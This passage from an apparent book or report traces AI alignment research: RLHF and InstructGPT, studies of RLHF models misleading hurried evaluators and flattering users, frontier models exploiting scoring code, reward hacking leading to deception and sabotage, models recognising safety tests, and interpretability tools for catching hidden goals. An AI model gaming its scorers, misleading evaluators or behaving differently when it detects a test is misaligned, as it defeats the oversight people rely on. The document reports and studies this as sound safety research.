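where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_SFT is the probability that the SFT model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.5, the answer loses 2.3 points, so the change pays only if the reward model scores it at least 2.3 points above an answer whose probability has stayed the same.

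The group called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should have come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

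Imitation alone had already produced a model that contractors preferred to GPT-3, so comparisons accounted for only part of the improvement. Many of the judges had also supplied the training data, although contractors who had supplied none had similar preferences. InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

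### Why companies adopted it

InstructGPT did better at what customers were paying for. About 57 per cent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18 per cent involved tasks such as classification and question answering, which public language datasets mostly tested. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on one popular collection of these datasets, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to that model's 78 per cent of the time. Unlike AlexNet, which had won on a measure the field already used, RLHF came with its own measure, human preference, which companies had a commercial reason to accept.

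Training the largest InstructGPT model also took much less computing than training GPT-3, 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a drop the group called an "alignment tax". The group removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. They warned that companies might not adopt a safety technique with a high tax.

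A company that already trained language models could adopt RLHF without new kinds of hardware or software, because a reward model is a language model with a different final layer and PPO already existed. Researchers could also improve each part separately. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains the language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In Kuhn's terms, GPT-3's failure to follow instructions was an anomaly that obstructed ordinary work, and InstructGPT was an exemplar that left other researchers with puzzles to solve.

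### How much of the objective changed

RLHF puts human judgment into the objective. GPT-3's loss did not depend on whether people liked its answers, whereas InstructGPT's reward depended on what people had preferred. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of the assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. A learned reward is also less likely to contain a glaring loophole than one written by hand, because people can see the resulting behaviour and mark it down.

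However, RLHF uses the learned reward much as the standard model of AI uses any other. In the 2017 experiments, the group came close to Russell's idea by training three reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. But the robot's program received only the average of the models' scores. If two models score a clip at +1 and the third scores it at −1, the program receives a reward of 0.33, just as it would if all three had agreed on 0.33. So uncertainty helped the researchers choose questions but gave the program no reason to ask one or to let someone stop it. InstructGPT learned from a single reward model, and its training contained nothing like the off switch in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game.

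It is also unclear whose preferences such a model has learned. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and usually only one contractor judged each comparison. OpenAI's researchers gave the contractors instructions, and OpenAI's customers chose the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of this particular group of contractors, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

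RLHF therefore changed where the objective comes from but not how the machine pursues it, which is much less than Russell wants. Even so, thousands of engineers who have never read him now treat teaching machines what people want as part of their job.

### Approval, persuasion and flattery

A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good for them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's problems into those that better RLHF could solve and those that require something else. Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, two founders of the assistance-game programme, co-wrote the survey. It classes evaluators' careless mistakes as solvable, but not the fact that people can be misled. In one experiment it cites, people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging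 its movements on a flat screen. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes language models more misleading. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. They asked people to judge the outputs and gave them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose.

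The group also examined the questions that a model got wrong both before and after RLHF. When the reward model had been trained on the same kind of question, people approved 41 per cent of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65 per cent after. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try. The models were small, the judges were hurried, and the programming reward was deliberately crude, based on only the two simplest tests to imitate what people do. The results are good evidence of what happens when answers are too hard for judges to check in the time they have.

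The evidence on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is less clear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured which of 23 features of an answer predicted people's choices in a public set of human comparisons. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Many researchers concluded that RLHF causes sycophancy.

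*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) supports a weaker claim. In three such datasets, the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the stages of training directly, using three families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. In one of the three tests, a user describes herself and her opinions and asks the model which of two positions it supports. This is how often each model sided with her:

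| Model | After predicting text | After imitation (SFT) | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Across all three tests, preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery was already present after the models had learned to imitate example answers. This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for small open models. Human approval may still have contributed indirectly, because developers often take their example answers from other companies' chatbots, which had been through RLHF. After imitation training, OLMo 3's largest increase in flattery in the table came in its last stage, which rewarded answers that passed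 automatic checks.

### Christiano's assessment and the charge of acceleration

Critics in the safety community also accuse RLHF research of speeding up commercial AI, which would be a large capabilities externality. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT came out. He had always expected simple RLHF to fail on tasks that people cannot judge. He had wanted to work on that problem, but it was hard to interest anyone in the failures of a method nobody had built yet. The proposed remedies, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also required RLHF as a component.

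Christiano still thought the work had been worthwhile. He estimated that his own research at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days, and that avoiding RLHF would have made later progress more abrupt. But he rejected the idea that progress in RLHF is generally progress in alignment, and wrote that each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

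Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they noticed they were using different definitions of investment. Habryka guessed that total spending on AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and he worried more about the number of companies that had joined the race.

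Both men were guessing, and the most relevant evidence was ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues had found that RLHF made their models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size did, which supports Habryka's view. But they had also found that imitation alone improved the models substantially, which supports Christiano's. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behaviour embarrassed the company in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he based this on another commenter's guess.

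Another participant in the discussion objected that debate and similar methods had hardly worked on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. This seems a fairer criticism than the charge of acceleration, because it doesn't depend on how much money ChatGPT attracted. It assumes that companies would have developed RLHF on their own, which is likely because RLHF is useful to them.

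### Rewards from automatic checks

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and assigns the reward. The program might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on a set of tests. These checks are inexpensive and, unlike human raters, aren't affected by fatigue or flattery. Some developers add this stage after RLHF or a similar method, so a single model may have learned from human examples, human preferences and automatic checks.

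Training a model against a check that someone writes in advance is largely a return to fixed objectives. Russell accepts fixed objectives for tasks whose goal people can write down in full, and a mathematics problem with a known answer is close to such a task. Writing software usually isn't, because a program can pass all its tests without doing everything the customer wants.

Reinforcement learning is good at finding the difference between what a check rewards and what the task is meant to achieve. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the check 30 per cent of the time and a trick passes it 90 per cent of the time. At first, a model may use the trick in only one attempt in a thousand. But the trick earns three times as much reward on average, so if the model tries it often enough for training to reinforce it, the trick will become more common until it replaces honest attempts.

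*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured this effect on tasks with written rules that a program could apply exactly, which let the researchers calculate the true reward for every output. They trained models with 4 billion parameters using versions of the checker that each had an error in one stage. Compared with training on the exact reward, one overly lenient checker reduced the true reward in every repetition of the experiment, and a second lenient checker did more harm. The authors warn that they tested only one kind of task and one training method.

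For the many questions whose answers a program cannot look up, developers may write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and have a second language model grade each answer against it. This grader is also a learned judge, so the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method for medical and scientific questions, and compared the grader's scores with those of a panel of reference models. Scores from a weak grader, which agreed with the panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time, rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With a grader that agreed 92 per cent of the time, the model still exploited errors, but fewer of them.

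### Models that exploit their scorers

The same behaviour has appeared in the most capable commercial models. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, described several cases in models from different developers. The models got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. When METR's researchers asked about this behaviour, the models correctly identified it as something users would not want and disavowed it.

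MIRI, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, reports in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that one model exploited the scoring in 80 per cent of attempts. It did so in 95 per cent of attempts when the prompt told it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The instruction plainly didn't prevent the exploitation, though the increase may not be meaningful.

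These cases are a problem for the idea of making AI safe mainly by teaching it what people want. The models could already describe what people wanted, but their training had rewarded something else. An assistance game might not avoid this, since a model could also exploit the judge that calculates its reward.

Exploiting a scorer may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit scorers in its own training environments also became deceptive and tried to sabotage other work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, only partly reproduced this effect using publicly available models and code.

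Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models exploit their scorers. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) notes that researchers still have limited ways to measure this across models and tasks, and proposes planting loopholes in test environments so that a program can detect when a model uses one. METR's cases came from difficult technical tasks, so they don't show how often models mislead people who make everyday requests, such as asking for help with a letter.

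Reward hacking, one of Amodei and colleagues' five problems, is now a practical nuisance for people with no particular interest in safety, because a model that cheats on its training tasks doesn't learn the skill its developers want. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, treats the code it scores as potentially hostile, and its scoring system was deliberately attacked to find weaknesses before it was used.

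Most engineers who find such a weakness correct the scorer and train again. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, describes an example. A model in training learned to confuse the language model that graded part of its work, and the exploit stopped after the developers added another check. This repair is sensible if somebody notices the problem, but Wen and colleagues' judges often missed wrong answers, even with a bonus for spotting them.

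## Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. People who see only a model's outputs can miss a wrong answer or a trick, as the people who rated RLHF models did. In 2020 mechanistic interpretability was the project of a few people at OpenAI. By 2025 interpretability was the largest topic in safety research accepted at major conferences, though one of the field's best-known teams gave up its original goal that year.

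### Reading a program without its source code

Developers can inspect every parameter of a network, but they can't tell from billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, wanted to work out the algorithms the numbers encode. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the field's name to him. He and his colleagues first used the name publicly in a series of articles about image classifiers, published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. Olah wanted the name to distinguish the work from saliency maps, the dominant method at the time, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. A saliency map might show that a dog's ears mattered, but not how the network got from those pixels to the word "dog".

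Some of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They compared themselves to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program, which is very hard for people to read.

### Induction heads

The group's best-known early result explains how a language model continues a repeated pattern. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head working on token i gives every token j up to that point a relevance score s_ij, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

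$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose the input is A B A B A. A head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the one before it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | B | A |
| Record of the previous token | – | A | B | A | B |

The induction head sits in a later layer. Position 5 contains an A, so the head there gives high scores to positions whose record contains A. Positions 2 and 4 match, and both contain B, so the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. If the two matching positions score 6 and the other three score 0, the matching positions receive 99.6 per cent of the attention weight. The same mechanism can complete an unusual surname that has appeared only once before.

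A newcomer can check this on a laptop with a small public model such as GPT-2. She gives it a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens in the first string follow no pattern, no model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can achieve an expected loss on it below about 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. On the copy, the loss falls sharply. She then switches off the heads that behave as the explanation describes. If the loss on the copy rises again, and switching off other heads has little effect, she has evidence that the heads she switched off first cause the behaviour.

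Other researchers had already described single attention heads that behaved predictably. The advance was to explain how two heads work together. However, the explanation is incomplete by the strictest definition of mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that it doesn't cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to B to predicting B.

### Sparse autoencoders

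Individual neurons are often hard to explain because many respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept can have its own pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction, and these directions can overlap.

Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activity of (−1, 1.73) then represents the second concept at strength 2, although both neurons are active and neither alone stands for that concept. The same activity could also represent the three concepts at strengths 1, 3 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. To choose between these descriptions, a researcher has to assume that only a few concepts are present at once.

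A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network built on that assumption. It converts the activity x into a long list of feature strengths f, none of them negative, and uses them to reconstruct an approximation x̂. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which is 2 for the first description above and 5 for the other, so training favours the first. In a real language model, x has thousands of entries and f has many more. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

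Anthropic researchers reported promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2023, and many other groups took up the method. These groups could compare versions by measuring how accurately each SAE reconstructed the model's internal activity and how few features it used.

### What drew people in

Distill's articles had interactive diagrams, so readers could see what activated a neuron before reading any mathematics. Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, wrote a popular guide for beginners in 2022 and soon followed it with a list of 200 open problems, graded by difficulty. Free software let people record and alter the activity inside small public models. DeepMind and EleutherAI, a non-profit, released pretrained SAEs, and on the website Neuronpedia anyone can type a sentence and see which features activate. A student with one graphics processor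 could get a first result in days.

The tools attracted people to the field, and many newcomers also came from outside machine learning because they thought language models might threaten human survival and hoped that understanding the models would help. The mentoring programme MATS became a common way into the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention the attraction of free pizza at student societies and millions of dollars in grants from charities linked to effective altruism.

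Supporters of another agenda could copy much of this. To attract people to assistance games, for example, they could publish a fast simulator, ready-made models of human behaviour, a tutorial that ends with a working assistant, and a list of problems graded by difficulty. Interactive articles would be harder to produce, since they take a long time to make. Distill's volunteer editors suspended the journal in 2021, partly because of burnout.

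The independence of interpretability research would be harder to copy. A student can study a trained model without human participants, an expensive training run or an opinion about what AI should be for. Research on assistance games, by contrast, needs realistic data about people and is meant to change how engineers design machines.

### The largest group of safety papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It counted 2,182 as safety research, and 761 of those were mainly about interpretability. The next largest subject was red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), with 422 papers.

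Interpretability and the much smaller subject of monitoring together fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number on these two subjects rose from 19 to about 417. Interpretability kept growing, but work on attacking and constraining language models grew faster.

The figure of 761 overstates the size of the mechanistic branch, because it includes any study that gives general insight into how models represent information or reason. But it leaves out workshop papers and blog posts, and until mid-2023 most mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums. The range of researchers in the field is further evidence of its standing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits, and universities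 such as Harvard, MIT and Northeastern.

Mechanistic interpretability has helped to add safety researchers and make the topic respectable. It has done much less for CHAI's aim of changing the objectives that AI research assumes, because an engineer can go on training models to optimise a fixed objective while a colleague studies what the training produced. It also met little of the resistance that Frickel and Gross expect, since few machine learning researchers had anything to lose from it, and the strongest complaints came from interpretability researchers themselves.

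### The language researchers who were there first

Olah's approach was new in image recognition but not in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. NLP researchers had been examining the insides of neural networks since about 2016. They had their own workshop from 2018, and their main conference added a track on the subject in 2020. Their methods included studying attention, tracing behaviour to individual neurons, and training small classifiers called probes to detect information in a network's internal activity.

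Many of the newcomers didn't know this work. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Popular tutorials started the field's history in 2021 or 2022, and the two groups of researchers used different forums and conferences. Nanda's guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching, a technique for copying activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

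The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, so their history isn't neutral, but they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They say academics adopted the word "mechanistic" because students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. As a result, the word can now refer to a method, a social network or the whole of interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box*, however, reports that academics have not widely adopted the term.

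Rediscovery wastes time, and it also meant that the newcomers didn't learn from the older field's mistakes. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. They learned to compare every probe with a simple alternative, called a baseline. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had to learn to do the same several years later.

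### Hendrycks's case against the field

Dan Hendrycks had urged safety researchers to choose problems with good metrics. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, he and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability. They compare a large model to the weather, a complex system that nobody forecasts by following each molecule. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, and they argue that if someone could summarise its behaviour in a paragraph, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model. A summary would also have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

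Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but it vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task. When the team slightly changed the task's format, those parts explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that the field survives because it appeals to mathematically minded people who want a tidy explanation, and because Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders support it.

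Some of this criticism is unfair. The list of failures includes saliency maps, but Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from them. The argument about terabytes counts against explaining a whole model, but not against explaining a single behaviour, as induction heads do briefly. The point about unusual cases is stronger, because an auditor looking for deception needs to know what her explanation leaves out.

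Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can link to properties such as honesty and then strengthen or weaken. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, called representation engineering, so he has a stake in the comparison. Yonatan Belinkov, an NLP researcher, had criticised an early paper on representation engineering for ignoring about five years of related work. NLP researchers made the same complaint about mechanistic interpretability.

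Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written a month earlier that interpretability might provide something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also hoped it would help companies use AI where the law requires them to explain decisions, and help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. Hendrycks and Hiscott answered that the comparison supports their own approach, because an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron.

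### Google DeepMind changes course

The most damaging evidence against SAEs came from a Google DeepMind team that had once named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

Smith and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe, which works like Rosenblatt's perceptron but takes the model's internal activity as input. They trained both methods on about 4,000 requests, some disguised by prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with disguises absent from the training data. The probe had an obvious advantage on familiar requests because it learned directly from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected SAE features to do better on the new requests,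 since a classifier that used a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new requests. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the SAE had lost useful information.

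SAEs did help the group notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could do this too. They compared SAEs with baselines in conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

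Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind stopped giving priority to basic SAE research. At the end of 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had also given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. SAE reconstructions still contained large errors. When researchers switched off one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which made the experiment hard to interpret. Models had also begun to reason at length and use other software, which existing techniques handled badly. The team decided to choose practical tests of whether a method worked, and to try the simplest method first.

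Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, illustrated the new approach with an example from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, largely because it could recognise the tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, and used the difference v to weaken that recognition in the model's activity h:

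$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. With this change, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. After years of investment, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this subtraction. DeepMind's team warns that such results are hard to verify, because altering a model's activity may cause misbehaviour as well as reveal it.

The withdrawal was partial. The team still uses SAEs to look for things nobody has thought of, and does not want all work on complete reverse-engineering to stop. Nanda had already argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, that a partial understanding of models would be useful alongside other safety methods.

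*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to the new policy, objects that if interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, the work that survives will be whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. DeepMind's team had anticipated this objection, noting that a test can measure understanding. In one such test, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to discover it. This kind of test depends on somebody knowing the right answer, so it is less useful for a model whose goals nobody chose.

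### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a tool from Anthropic that might meet DeepMind's demand for usefulness. The Jacobian lens lists words that a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

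The derivative measures how a small change to the activity at token t affects the last layer's activity at the same token or a later one, t′. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to a single context. Multiplying any new activity by J_ℓ and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The method improves on the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger published on LessWrong in 2020.

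When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed the concept "Spanish". After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named the franc when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But it continued the passage in Spanish. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses what the lens detects, because changing the concept changed the answers. It is also evidence that much of the model's processing happens elsewhere. By one estimate, the lens captures less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activity.

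In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. Removing those concepts could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". With a linear probe, an auditor would have needed to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it.

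Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and captures even those imperfectly. A harmful plan could also depend on activity that the lens doesn't detect. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nanda repeated some of the results on a public model, which matters because outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internals to check them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the work an important step towards interpretability. *J-Space* (2026), a more sceptical article, points out that researchers have claimed to read language models' minds several times before.

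The lens supports parts of both sides' arguments. It gives auditors information from inside the model, as interpretability researchers had promised. But it does so by averaging over a vast number of computations without explaining each one, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had recommended.

### Attractive, workable and useful

Mechanistic interpretability was popular, and ordinary research groups could take it up and report progress. But their progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was mostly in reconstruction and sparsity, and nobody knew how small the reconstruction errors had to be before an SAE could help catch a dangerous model. DeepMind's team later concluded that it had learned little from its first six months of work on SAEs about whether they could make a model's activity interpretable.

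In Kuhn's terms, induction heads and the first SAEs were exemplars. They left many puzzles to solve, and people who solve such puzzles seldom test the approach itself. About a year and a half after the 2023 results that made SAEs popular, Smith and colleagues tested them against the simplest available method on a task that mattered to people outside the field. The founders of another agenda could include such a comparison in their first list of starter problems, and it might take a student a few weeks.

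## Training programmes and private funding

People can now learn almost any kind of AI safety research, including mechanistic interpretability, without enrolling at a university. Charities run free introductory courses, technical bootcamps and paid research fellowships, and a small group of donors pays for most of them. The organisers want to build a research community quickly and largely outside academia.

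Transformer describes why newcomers might avoid universities and AI companies. A doctoral student in computer science typically receives about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, and American federal agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research. AI companies pay well and have the best models, but they restrict what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research give researchers more freedom than companies do and work faster than university departments, but they need recruits who can start work without years of training.

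### From introductory course to research job

The intended route into the field begins with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, and more than 10,000 people have since taken its free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. According to its *About us* page, it has also awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

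Someone who wants to do technical research might apply to ARENA, a five-week course in London. Participants build a language model from scratch, reproduce results from interpretability papers, write their own version of PPO and design tests for language models. ARENA received 571 applications for the course that ended in June 2026, and 26 people completed it. Twelve of them held or were studying for a doctorate, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety.

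The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. For the round that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, free housing and meals, and up to $16,000 a month for computing. More than 80 per cent of the fellows who apply for a further six to twelve months of funding get it. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the larger non-profits, so fellows often work with possible employers. MATS has 631 alumni, and reports that 75 per cent of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

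Few people complete the whole route. A researcher who used to plan such pipelines recalls meeting people who had finished BlueDot's course, could not find a next step, and felt that organisers had made a research career sound easier to reach than it was. Some disappointment is unavoidable, since MATS has only about 120 places in each round. SPAR, a larger mentoring programme run by the charity Kairos, expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round, but it received 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many applicants to such programmes say that recent events drew them in, such as Claude Mythos or the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Like Hinton and Bengio, they seem to have responded to what AI systems could do.

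### How MATS chooses its fellows

Applications to MATS have nearly doubled since its sixth round, from 1,184 to 2,210 in the tenth, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* After removing duplicates, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 people through the tenth round, in summer 2026:

| Stage | People remaining | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
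| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Applied to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one mentor's team ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model also produced the scores that eliminated most people between the second and third stages. For experimental research, the most popular track, the score was

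$$C = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

R is the applicant's research skill, T is technical ability (half machine learning, with the rest split between software engineering and mathematics) and S is soft skills. The multiplier m depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the research they want to join. It is 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

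Suppose two applicants each score 7 out of 10 for technical ability and soft skills. One is an outstanding physicist with a research score of 9, and the other is a competent AI safety researcher with a score of 6. The 0.6 multiplier on the physicist's research score puts the safety researcher ahead, with a total of 0.5 × 6 + 3.5 = 6.5 against 0.5 × 0.6 × 9 + 3.5 = 6.2. This is defensible when a fellow has only twelve weeks to produce something, but it makes the programme worse at recruiting people who think differently from those already in the field. MATS also found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference.

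The scores predict admission much better than they predict research performance. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. Results on a standard programming test helped predict who got in, but had almost no correlation with the ratings. In three successive rounds, everything in the application together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Mentors rated only admitted applicants, whose scores were fairly similar, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Even so, many applicants who narrowly missed a place were probably as good as some who got one.

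### What would have happened anyway

The share of MATS alumni who work in AI safety does not show how many do so because of the programme. If 60 out of every 100 would have found such work without MATS, the programme accounts for only 15 of the 75 who did. If 20 would have, it accounts for 55. To estimate its effect, MATS would need to know what happened to similar people who did not take part.

Applicants are unusually determined to enter the field. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 returning applicants in the summer 2026 round, about a quarter of the total. ARENA's report shows why jobs can be hard to attribute to a training course. Six participants had full-time safety jobs lined up by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Six others were in hiring processes, and ARENA credits the course or its shared office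 for two of those.

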